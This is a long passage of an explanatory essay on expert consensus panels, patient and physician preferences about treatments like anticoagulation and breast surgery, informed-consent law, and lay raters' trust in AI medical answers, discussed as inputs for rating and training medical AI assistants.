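Researchers in Madrid later devised a measure that works for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares that distance with a threshold:

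threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × A

A is how far the midpoint between those two percentiles lies from 5, the centre of the scale. If the distance between the percentiles exceeds the threshold, the panel disagrees. For the nine ratings above, the percentiles are 4.6 and 8, so the distance is 3.4. Their midpoint is 6.3, which makes A 1.3 and the threshold 4.3. Since 3.4 is less than 4.3, the panel does not disagree and the operation is appropriate after all.

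The two rules rarely conflict. Fitch and colleagues report that investigators who looked closely at cases where they did found that the newer rule seemed to make more sense, because it takes account of which way most of the panel leans. That is a fair argument if the aim is to estimate how much surgery in a country is unjustified, but a patient considering the operation would probably still want to know that a third of the experts thought it would do more harm than good.

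### Whether another panel would agree

A standard is of little use if it depends on which experts happened to serve on the panel. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested whether different panels would reach the same judgments. From lists of experts nominated by medical societies, they drew three separate nine-member panels on coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three on hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. The panels on each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

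| Judgment | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularization is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularization is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same kappa, although the heart panels agreed far more often. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 90% agreement on inappropriate heart procedures but only about 54% on hysterectomy. The heart panels evidently put almost all the scenarios in the same category, so they would often have matched by chance. Their agreement on which patients needed the procedure was much better than chance.

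When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel. They concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but that its criteria should not by themselves direct anyone's care. Coulter and colleagues are more positive, and argue that the panels vary much less than doctors deciding alone. Both can be right, since a panel can improve on one doctor's opinion and still be too inconsistent to decide a single patient's care.

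Larger panels are steadier, up to a point. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between cases. If raters' errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Murphy and colleagues describe a 1972 study of the quality of medical care in which it took 16 to 28 judges to reach a reliability of 0.95 on a single case. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates a panel's reliability to its size, a single judge would have a reliability of about 0.4 to 0.54. If it is 0.4, three judges together would reach 0.67, six would reach 0.80 and twelve would reach 0.89. This fits Murphy and colleagues' view that reliability probably falls quickly below about six members and improves only slowly above about twelve.

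Delphi surveys can be much bigger because participants don't have to meet. Manyara and colleagues took three surveys with 175 to 553 participants, drew random groups of different sizes from them, and checked how often a group's median rating for an item exactly matched that of the full survey. Groups of 20 matched on 67% of items on average, groups of 60 on 81% and groups of 80 on 84%. Doubling the group size from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. Exact matching is a strict test, because a group with a median of 8 instead of 7 fails even though both ratings are favourable.

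Medical researchers don't always follow their field's advice on panel size. When no single test can establish who has a disease, they sometimes use an expert panel's diagnosis as the reference standard, the set of judgments they treat as correct. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* found that the vast majority of these panels had three or fewer members, even though researchers use panels because the diagnosis isn't straightforward.

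### Who sits on the panel

Adding members to a panel doesn't help much if they all lean the same way. The clearest finding about panels is that doctors who perform a procedure approve of it more often than other doctors do. Murphy and colleagues report a comparison of members of mixed panels who all rated the same scenarios. The figures are the percentage of scenarios that each group rated appropriate.

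| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Doctors in related fields | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography (imaging the heart's arteries) | 58 | 45 | 23 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47 | 39 | 31 |
| Carotid endarterectomy (clearing a neck artery) | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Cataract surgery | 53 | 54 | 40 |
| Coronary angioplasty (widening a heart artery) | 36 | 42 | 27 |

The pattern has exceptions. Doctors in related fields favored angioplasty more than the cardiologists who perform it did. Primary care doctors gave the lowest figure in every row.

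Panels drawn from one specialty show the same effect. An all-surgeon panel rated gallbladder removal appropriate in 29% of scenarios, while a mixed panel did so in 13%. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares a panel of ophthalmologists with two mixed panels. The ophthalmologists rated surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of scenarios, and the mixed panels did so in about 7%. But of 1,020 operations actually performed, the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person each judged 92% appropriate. A bias obvious across thousands of hypothetical scenarios may make little difference among the patients surgeons actually treat.

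None of this shows who is right, because people who perform an operation may know the evidence on it better, or they may know less about the alternatives. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found little general evidence that any characteristic besides specialty affects a panel's judgments. They prefer mixed panels, which can consider more opinions. They also found that people whose work would be measured against a set of criteria were more critical of the criteria than others were.

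Even when a panel mixes specialties, its final ratings may not reflect every view. On the procedures where researchers tracked how ratings changed between rounds, primary care doctors moved further towards the group's median than the specialists did. They may have learned from the specialists or deferred to them.

Combining the ratings can also hide a disagreement between professions. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, re-examined a RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The panel's conclusions had conflicted with recommendations from vascular surgeons' societies. The vascular surgeons on the panel had agreed with the societies more than the other panelists had, rating surgery 5.1 on average against the others' 4.5, but the panel's published ratings concealed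 this difference.

### Is consensus evidence of truth?

If nine doctors each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine learned the answer from the same textbook, they will all agree but still be right only 70% of the time. So agreement is strong evidence when the experts could easily have gone wrong in different ways. Murphy and colleagues warn that a consensus process can capture "collective ignorance" as well as collective knowledge.

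When a panel of experts rated carotid endarterectomy in 1984, only one randomised trial of the operation existed. Six more followed over the next 14 years, which let researchers check the panel's ratings against later evidence. Fitch and colleagues report that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings of 44 scenarios and refuted none. This is impressive given how little evidence the experts had. But those scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed, so the panel's ratings for the rest remained untested.

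In another experiment, sixteen nominal groups of GPs, some of which also included specialists, rated treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Their ratings agreed with the research evidence on 51% of 192 scenarios. Groups that received a literature review agreed with the evidence more often. Agreement was also more likely when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed, which suggests that prior opinions influenced how some groups interpreted the evidence.

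A more repeatable method does not necessarily get closer to the evidence. *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) describes four Delphi groups and four nominal groups, with 213 participants. The Delphi ratings were more reliable, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89 against 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups, but the two methods did not differ overall in how well they matched the research. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch panel through two rounds on 1,126 heart scenarios. Agreement rose and many equivocal ratings became definite, but according to Murphy and colleagues, it is unclear whether such convergence makes a group more accurate.

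Advice on peanuts shows how badly a reasonable consensus can fail. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergy eat no peanuts until the age of three, and British advice was similar. Experts thought early exposure might sensitise an infant's immune system, but no trial had tested this. The Academy dropped the recommendation in 2008 for lack of evidence. In the LEAP trial of 2015, Du Toit and colleagues assigned 640 infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. All the infants had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. By the age of five, about 17% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with about 3% of those who ate it. Guidelines soon changed to recommend introducing peanut early to high-risk infants. A panel of paediatricians grading a chatbot in 2001 might well have agreed that avoiding peanuts was the safest advice, even though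 it led to more allergies.

Expert bodies sometimes disagree on questions that no trial has settled. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, recommended in 2024 that women at average risk of breast cancer have a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. The American College of Radiology, whose members read mammograms, recommends one every year from 40, with no fixed age for stopping. Annual screening finds some cancers sooner but causes more false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. Professional bias may be part of the reason for the split, which resembles the one on RAND panels between doctors who perform a procedure and primary care doctors. But trials also haven't established how many extra deaths annual screening would prevent, and the two bodies may weigh a death prevented against a false alarm differently. An assistant that tells a 45-year-old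 to come back in two years is following the Task Force's guideline and contradicting the College's.

Expert agreement therefore deserves most trust when it rests on good trials and goes only slightly beyond what they tested. Fitch and colleagues suggest that the hysterectomy panels agreed less because the evidence on that operation was weaker. Where trials are missing, consensus may still be the best guide a doctor has, but it should be easy to overturn.

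### What AI rating tasks usually lack

A RAND panellist may spend five to ten hours reading the evidence before rating anything. Someone comparing two AI answers usually isn't given evidence to review, and a rater who relies on memory can pass on an outdated belief.

Developers also tend to use whichever raters they can recruit, while the organisers of a consensus panel choose members for their specialties. A Delphi panel is not a random sample of the profession (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), but readers can at least see which kinds of expert took part and allow for their leanings. If a developer reports only that "physicians" preferred an answer about knee surgery, readers can't tell whether those physicians were surgeons.

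Raters also seldom find out when they have misread a question, or have pictured a healthy 30-year-old while a colleague pictured a frail 80-year-old. RAND panels include a discussion partly to catch such misunderstandings.

The most important gap may be the lack of a category for disagreement that remains after discussion. Suppose the nine experts who split over the operation had compared two AI answers, one recommending it and one advising against it. If they had voted in line with their ratings, six would have chosen the first and three the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer would score ln(6/3), or about 0.69, higher, and training would push the assistant towards recommending the operation. The RAND panel would have recorded the case as uncertain, and an assistant trained on that verdict could learn to tell the patient that experts are divided.

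Developers couldn't simply copy these methods. A RAND panel rates a fixed list of scenarios, while people ask chatbots about anything, and two answers can differ in tone and clarity as well as in their advice. The panels also judge for an average patient, though researchers have tried showing them data on what patients prefer, as in *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*. Rating is fast, and Fitch and colleagues say a practised panellist gets through 150 to 200 scenarios an hour. Most of the work is in reviewing the evidence and defining the cases, and a developer could reuse it across thousands of similar questions until new trials made it out of date.

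## When patients and clinicians weigh the same outcomes differently

A RAND panel rates a treatment for an average patient, but the 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation wants to know what she should do. Her decision is preference-sensitive, meaning the answer depends on how she weighs a stroke against a bleed. If doctors and patients weighed the two alike, a clinician's rating of the advice she receives could substitute for her own. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking both groups to make her choice.

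### Two ways to measure a preference

Researchers need to know how many bleeds a person would accept to avoid one stroke. Asking which they would rather avoid isn't much help, because someone can dread strokes more and still refuse a drug that causes too many bleeds. In a probability trade-off, an interviewer holds one risk fixed and varies the other until the person changes their mind.

Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, used this method in Nova Scotia. They interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients who didn't have it but were at high risk. The interviewers described strokes and bleeds with picture charts and gave everyone the same baseline risks: of 100 untreated people, 12 will have a stroke within two years and 3 will have a severe bleed.

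To find out how much protection would justify warfarin, the interviewer fixed severe bleeds on the drug at 5 in 100 and asked whether the person would take it if it cut strokes from 12 to 0. If the person agreed, the next chart showed a cut from 12 to 11. If they refused that, the next showed a cut from 12 to 1. The charts kept alternating between large and small cuts until the interviewer found the smallest one the person would accept. Alternating makes the first number less likely to anchor the answer. Another set of charts fixed the benefit at 8 fewer strokes and varied the number of bleeds. Physicians answered the same questions about what they would recommend.

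A discrete-choice experiment never asks for a threshold. Each person chooses between invented drugs that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out from many choices how much each difference counted. For *Physician and Patient Preferences for Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation Therapies*, patients and 200 physicians each answered 12 such questions about drugs that varied in stroke risk, bleeding risk, convenience, dosing frequency and cost. A simple version of the model gives each drug a value V:

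V = (w_stroke × stroke risk) + (w_bleed × bleeding risk) + …

As in a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two such scores into the probability of each choice, but here the score is built from a separate weight for each outcome. Suppose the weights estimated from people's choices are −0.8 for each stroke per hundred people and −0.4 for each bleed. If drug A causes 2 fewer strokes and 3 more bleeds per hundred people than drug B, its score is higher by 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the model predicts that 60% of people would choose it. The stroke weight is twice the bleed weight, which implies that people would accept up to two bleeds to avoid one stroke.

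Researchers can separate the weight people give to stroke risk from the weight they give to bleeding risk because they design the pairs so that the two risks vary independently. Differences between chatbot answers rarely vary independently. A reply that mentions more risks is usually also longer and more cautious, so researchers can't tell from a rater's choice which difference decided it.

Both methods depend on people understanding the questions. *Importance of attributes and willingness to pay for oral anticoagulant therapy* reports a Chinese experiment with 506 patients, in which 7.1% failed to pick the clearly better drug in a test question. Devereaux and colleagues set similar questions at the start and excluded anyone who got them wrong.

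### How many bleeds for one stroke

The Nova Scotia patients were more willing to use warfarin than the physicians were to recommend it. The figures below are per 100 people over two years, and the ranges come from Tom Fahey's commentary, which the journal printed with the study.

| | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent (mean) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Range | 1 to 11 | 1 to 6 |
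| Would accept warfarin to prevent just one stroke | 74% | 38% |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable for 8 fewer strokes (mean) | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Range | 1 to 22 | 1 to 22 |

On average, patients would accept 2.2 extra bleeds for each stroke prevented, while physicians would accept 1.3. The patients' average probably understates what they would tolerate, because 57% of them accepted 22 extra bleeds in total, the most that the charts offered.

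In the invented figures for the 72-year-old woman, the drug causes 4 bleeds and prevents 6 strokes, or two-thirds of a bleed per stroke prevented. The average patient and the average physician would both choose it. But each group also included someone who would accept only one extra bleed to prevent eight strokes, and that person should turn the drug down. The researchers found no association between patients' bleeding thresholds and their age, sex, income or education, although 61 people are too few to rule one out. An assistant would therefore have little basis for guessing the woman's priorities from her age.

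Part of the gap between the groups may come from how the researchers ran the study. One person interviewed all the patients and another all the physicians, and the patients' interviews took longer. None of the patients had lived through a stroke or a severe bleed. Physicians may also have considered things the charts left out, such as deaths from bleeding. Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008) raised that possibility in the plan for a follow-up study, *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*. They also raised the possibility of a psychological cause, that doctors see the bleeds a prescription causes but never the strokes it prevents.

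*Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up study in Spain with 96 patients and 96 physicians. The plan called for fuller descriptions of warfarin's inconveniences and a much higher ceiling on the number of bleeds. Participants said how many extra bleeds they would accept if warfarin prevented three more strokes per hundred than aspirin did. This time there was no average gap between the groups, as both had a median of 10 extra bleeds, but patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and physicians' from 0 to 50. Some people in both groups would accept fewer than 10 bleeds, while a cluster of patients, but no such cluster of physicians, would accept more than 35.

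If a developer had replaced every physician in the Spanish study with a patient, the median verdict would have been the same and still wrong for a great many of the people it was meant to serve.

Discrete-choice results from Japan look more like the Canadian ones. Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, surveyed 152 patients and 164 physicians. Patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians gave the two equal weight. For less serious bleeds that still need medical attention, the ratio was 16 for patients and 2.7 for physicians. Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell a blood thinner, and the finding that patients accept bleeding risk to avoid a stroke suits both companies.

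Patients and clinicians don't always differ in that way. Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*, asked 230 patients and 194 cardiologists in Türkiye to pick the most and least important features of a blood thinner from a series of lists. Stroke prevention accounted for 57% of the total importance for patients and 74% for cardiologists, and major bleeding accounted for 20% and 23%, so both groups rated stroke prevention roughly three times as important as bleeding. Patients cared more than cardiologists about whether an antidote existed and whether they would need regular blood tests. Nearly all the patients already took a blood thinner, so the sample included few if any people who had refused one. Pfizer, another seller of these drugs, employed some of the researchers.

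These studies provide moderate evidence that doctors fear bleeding more than patients do, and much stronger evidence that people within each group differ. A developer could measure a steady gap between the groups and adjust the physicians' ratings for it, but no adjustment can make one rating fit patients whose answers range from 0 to 100.

*The threshold model revisited* shows how far such a spread can move a medical decision. Its example is a person who has had a clot in a vein and might stay on a blood thinner to prevent another. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk of another clot exceeds this threshold:

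threshold = (badness of a bleed relative to a clot) × (bleeding risk on treatment) / (share of clots prevented)

If a drug prevents 81% of clots but carries a 4.8% risk of bleeding, it is worth taking for someone who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad only if their risk of another clot is above 5.9%. That threshold falls to 4.4% for someone who thinks a bleed is three-quarters as bad as a clot, and to 0.3% for someone who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed. Two people with a 3% risk of another clot could therefore agree on every fact and rightly make opposite choices.

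### When doctors guess wrong

Doctors can allow for a patient's priorities only if they know them. Mulley and colleagues use the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed, and "preference misdiagnosis" for a mistaken one. Their article *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who had a mastectomy for breast cancer. Susan later learned that a friend with breast cancer had chosen hormone treatment alone because she expected to die of something else first, and realised that she would have done the same. Nobody recorded an error, because Susan did have cancer and the operation had removed it.

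Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

Mulley and colleagues credit both comparisons to a 2010 paper, which appears to be *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions*. Its purpose was to develop a questionnaire, not to estimate how often doctors misjudge patients, and on average only 17 patients and 21 clinicians answered each survey. Lee, Levin and Sepucha had earlier presented what seem to be the same surveys in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (2008), with 15 patients and 14 clinicians answering about surgery, and 17 patients and 27 clinicians answering about drug treatment after surgery.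 The percentages in both comparisons match these sample sizes. For surgery, 10 of 14 clinicians is 71% and one of 15 patients is 7%. For chemotherapy, 26 of 27 clinicians is 96% and 10 of 17 patients is 59%.

The 7% is probably one woman. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain such a wide gap between patients and clinicians, but the size of the gap is unreliable. The patients had also already been through treatment, and some may have come to accept losing a breast. Respondents picked only the three items that mattered most, so a woman could care a good deal about her breast and still leave it off her list.

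Larger studies suggest that many women do care about keeping the breast. In *Association Between Surgery Preference and Receipt in Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, 316 women with a very early form of breast cancer rated how important this was to them before surgery. The median rating was 7 out of 10, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 10. Most women also seem to get the operation that fits their goals. In *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery*, treatment matched the goals of 90.9% of women. The share was lower, at 82.8%, among women whose goals pointed to mastectomy, and patients reported that clinicians had mentioned the advantages of the breast-sparing operation far more often than those of mastectomy. These findings fit a milder version of the claim by Mulley and colleagues, which is that doctors may overestimate how much women want to keep a breast, and that women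 who would rather have it removed are the most likely to get an operation that doesn't match their goals.

### What informed patients choose

Shared decision making is meant to avoid such mistakes by having doctor and patient choose together. Mulley and colleagues describe it as three conversations. In "team talk", the doctor explains that more than one option is reasonable and that the best one depends on what matters to the patient. In "option talk", the doctor sets out the risks and benefits of each option, including watchful waiting where that makes sense, and notes how the patient reacts. In "decision talk", the doctor asks whether the patient is ready to choose or would like a recommendation. If the patient asks for a recommendation, the doctor should give one after checking what matters most to them. Reply C, which gave the 72-year-old the figures and asked what she feared most, covers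 much of this, but it would fail her if it never went on to answer her question.

Decision aids support these conversations. They are booklets, videos or websites that set out the options for one decision, often with the chance of each outcome, and help people work out what they care about. In several randomised trials, patients who used a decision aid chose less treatment. The chemotherapy figures below come from Sepucha and Belkora (2010), in *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care*, and the others from Mulley and colleagues.

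| Treatment | Chosen or preferred without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | 87% | 57% |
| Surgery for stable angina (chest pain on exertion) | 75% | 58% |
| Surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding | 48% | 38% |

The women in the last row also had an interview to clarify what they wanted from treatment. Kennedy, Sculpher and colleagues reported in 2002 that women who received the information without the interview had hysterectomies about as often as those who received neither. The information apparently made little difference unless women also had the interview.

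Whether people's informed choices match their own priorities is a fairer test of a decision aid than whether they choose less treatment, because whoever writes the aid could slant it against surgery. Mulley and Elwyn both disclosed financial ties to organisations that produce or distribute these tools. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had nearly 60 trials of decision aids to draw on in 2010 and 209 by its 2024 update. The update found that people who used an aid knew more, judged risks more accurately and more often made informed choices that fitted their values.

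For a developer, the order of events in these trials matters as much as the results. The patients learned the risks before they stated a preference. People who rate two chatbot replies about chemotherapy may not know how little it may add to survival in early disease, and the trials showed that such uninformed opinions can change.

### Showing patients' preferences to an expert panel

Perhaps clinicians could still do the rating if someone told them what patients want. Herman, Whitley and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, tried this with two RAND panels on spinal manipulation and mobilization, hands-on treatments that chiropractors and some other clinicians use. Nine experts had rated the treatments for chronic low back pain in 2015, and eleven had rated them for chronic neck pain, using RAND's scale of 1 to 9. Each panel included clinicians who gave the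 treatments, clinicians who didn't, and researchers.

Almost three years later, the same people revised their old ratings at home in light of any new medical evidence, then met again for a day to discuss them. At the meeting, the researchers presented results from a large survey of people who saw chiropractors for back or neck pain. About two-thirds of those patients wanted temporary relief or prevention rather than a cure. They strongly preferred chiropractic care, and 84% said avoiding surgery was very or extremely important to their choice. A second presentation covered costs. The panellists then rated the scenarios again and noted which changes they made because of the presentations.

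Panellists changed very few ratings because of patients' preferences. On the back-pain panel, one of the eight members who attended changed 8 of 7,200 ratings. On the neck-pain panel, five of the eleven members changed 162 of 8,184 ratings, or 2%. Panellists changed far more ratings at the meetings for other reasons. The information on costs led to three changes, all for back pain.

Two members of the neck-pain panel made more than 70% of its rating changes. One lowered ratings, believing that patients who expect a treatment to fail are more likely to do badly. The other raised them, especially for patients under continued stress, assuming that the practitioner would deal with problems such as low expectations. Both treated what patients think as a clue to how well the treatment would work, and neither seems to have used it as evidence of how much patients value relief compared with the risk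 of harm.

Yet most panel members (seven of eight for back pain and eight of eleven for neck pain) said that patients' preferences could change their ratings. Several explained that the individual patient's view of the risks and benefits is what counts, and an average can't supply that view. Several also said that preferences should matter only when a treatment is medically acceptable.

The test was weak in some respects. The survey covered people who had already chosen chiropractors, so their enthusiasm was expected, and the presentation didn't give panellists a trade-off they could apply, such as how much risk patients would accept for a given amount of relief. Panellists could also see their old ratings, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Still, developers who try to correct clinician ratings by adding a page about typical patients to the instructions should expect a small effect.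 Writing specific patients into the scenarios would probably help more. For example, one 72-year-old might dread a bleed, while another might have watched her mother live for years after a stroke.

### From professional practice to what the patient would want to know

British courts have had to decide whose standard applies when a doctor doesn't tell a patient something. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician didn't warn her about shoulder dystocia, and at first the Scottish courts ruled for the health board. Many obstetricians wouldn't have warned her either, and under a 1985 House of Lords decision, doctors generally met their duty to warn if they said what a responsible body of doctors would have said.

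The UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The duty has narrow exceptions, such as when the information would seriously harm the patient's health.

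Mrs Montgomery's diabetes put her chance of shoulder dystocia at 9% to 10%. The chance that it would leave the baby with a severe lasting injury was well under 1%. The choice of standard matters here because a doctor thinking of the second number could honestly believe the subject wasn't worth raising, while a mother might want to hear about both risks.

Doctors keep a good deal of authority under this rule. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that professional judgment still determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. The patient's point of view determines which risks the doctor must explain.

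A rubric for a medical AI assistant has to settle the same question the courts did in these two cases. A criterion that gives points for "the risks most physicians would mention" follows the law as it stood before 2015. Under the newer test, a grader would also have to consider what the person wrote. The 72-year-old said that bleeding frightens her, so a reply to her that skips minor bleeds should lose points, even if the same reply would be fine for someone else.

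### Whose preferences should count

A health service that is considering whether to pay for a drug has to value its effects on thousands of future patients, whom it cannot ask. Economists do this by scoring each state of health on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health, with negative scores for states that people consider worse than death. In the time trade-off method, a person imagines living ten years with a condition and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the condition scores 0.7.

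People asked to value life with a condition may never have had it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) prefers values from the general public, because the public pays for the service and everyone is a potential patient. Sweden's agency for drug subsidies has favoured values from people who live with the condition. The two sets of values often differ, because people tend to adapt to a disability and rate life with it higher than outsiders expect.

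Suppose the public scores a form of blindness at 0.5 and blind people score it at 0.8. A treatment that restores full health for ten years is then worth 5 years of full health by the public's values but only 2 by the patients'. Extending a blind person's life by ten years is worth 5 by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. Using the patients' values would therefore favour extending blind people's lives over curing blindness. Patients who have adapted to a condition know what it is like, but their scores can also reflect lowered hopes, and economists haven't agreed on how much to discount the scores for adaptation.

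The 72-year-old's case is simpler because the choice and most of its consequences are hers. Her own preferences should decide it once the assistant knows them. The public's values should count when the harms fall on others, as with antibiotics. Before the patient has said anything, the assistant can use the preferences of people with atrial fibrillation to decide which outcomes to mention first and what to ask. Mulley and colleagues recommend that doctors start from such data, as they would with a medical diagnosis, and then correct their first estimate by talking to the patient.

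Researchers disagree about which patients should supply the data. Mulley and colleagues insist on people who are sick, and call hypothetical preferences "of dubious value". Devereaux and colleagues excluded people who had already made the decision, because people tend to reinterpret the facts to fit their choice. They cite a study in which patients who weren't taking warfarin required a larger benefit from it than patients who were. The best source would be people who have just received the diagnosis and haven't yet chosen. Devereaux and colleagues wanted to interview those people but found it impractical. A service that patients contact on the day of their diagnosis might be able to interview them, if they consent.

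### Uninformed, unstable and easily swayed

Many patients' preferences certainly rest on mistakes, but that alone doesn't make them too unreliable to use in training or grading an AI assistant. In one American study that Mulley and colleagues describe, nearly 90% of patients having a non-emergency procedure to widen a heart artery believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, although good evidence showed that it wouldn't. Their preference for fewer heart attacks was sound. Their false belief about how to achieve that needs correcting, and clinicians are well placed to correct it.

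The instability of patients' preferences is harder to dismiss. For *Measuring decision quality*, breast cancer survivors rated their treatment goals twice. The reliability of their answers ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so the ratings of some goals shifted noticeably between questionnaires. Thresholds from probability trade-offs seem steadier, and Devereaux and colleagues cite several studies in which they remained stable over time. Experts also change their ratings. In an earlier RAND study that Herman and colleagues mention, panellists rated the same scenarios again after six to eight months, and their new ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 with their first. These statistics aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that experts are modestly more consistent than patients, on a task that the experts had trained for.

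The wording of the odds can also change which treatment people choose. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues showed this in 1982 by asking people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of people when the figures were given as how many patients would live, and by 44% when the same figures were given as how many would die. Physicians were as susceptible as patients, so framing effects are no reason to prefer a doctor's judgment to a patient's. Teaching slides from the UNC Lineberger Cancer Network (2026) advise clinicians to state the survival and mortality figures together, which is easy for an AI assistant to do every time.

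The method used to measure patients' preferences can also change the recommendation. Devereaux and colleagues describe a study that compared probability trade-offs with decision analysis, in which researchers ask how bad each outcome would be and then calculate the best treatment. The two methods led to different recommendations for the same patients. When patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would rely on the trade-off as on the decision analysis. Showing patients both results is a reasonable way to settle such conflicts, since it lets them inspect each recommendation and reject it.

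Unlike an interviewer with a fixed script, an assistant chooses how to describe the woman's options when she first learns about them, so it partly shapes the preference it then tries to serve. If she reads in Reply A that 96 of 100 people on the drug avoid a stroke, but reads nothing about the bleeds, she may well take the drug, feel content and rate the reply highly. Her rating would be sincere, but it couldn't show whether the assistant had respected the priorities she already had or given her new ones without her noticing.

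## What lay raters can and cannot judge

Anyone who reads Reply A can tell at once whether it is clear, confident and reassuring. To verify it, a reader would have to find out how many strokes the drug prevents and how many bleeds it causes. Lay raters have no clinical training and often only a few minutes for each answer, so most never check. If the answers that convince people were usually the accurate ones, developers could use lay ratings instead of verifying answers.

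### Convincing answers and accurate ones

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), using 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers classed 44% of GPT-3's answers as low-accuracy, meaning that most of the physicians had answered "maybe" or worse.

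They then picked 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Accurate AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
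| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, including by about 0.2 standard deviations on trust, but chance could explain those gaps. The accurate AI answers scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the doctors' answers on trust, a statistically significant difference.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks. The doctors' answers were website posts averaging 47 words, some of them garbled, and six other physicians who rated the doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source also found no significant difference in accuracy. A better test of lay raters is how differently they judged the accurate and low-accuracy AI answers, and that difference was small. If a developer used their verdicts to filter GPT-3's 150 answers, 56% of which were accurate, about 58%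 of the answers that a participant called valid would be accurate, which is barely an improvement. A verdict of "not valid" is more informative, since only about a third of those answers would be accurate, but participants would reject fewer than one AI answer in ten.

In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence averaged roughly 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

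The study has limits. It used GPT-3, which is long out of date, and its "low accuracy" category included answers that one physician accepted and three were unsure about. The participants, mostly under 50, imagined themselves as patients.

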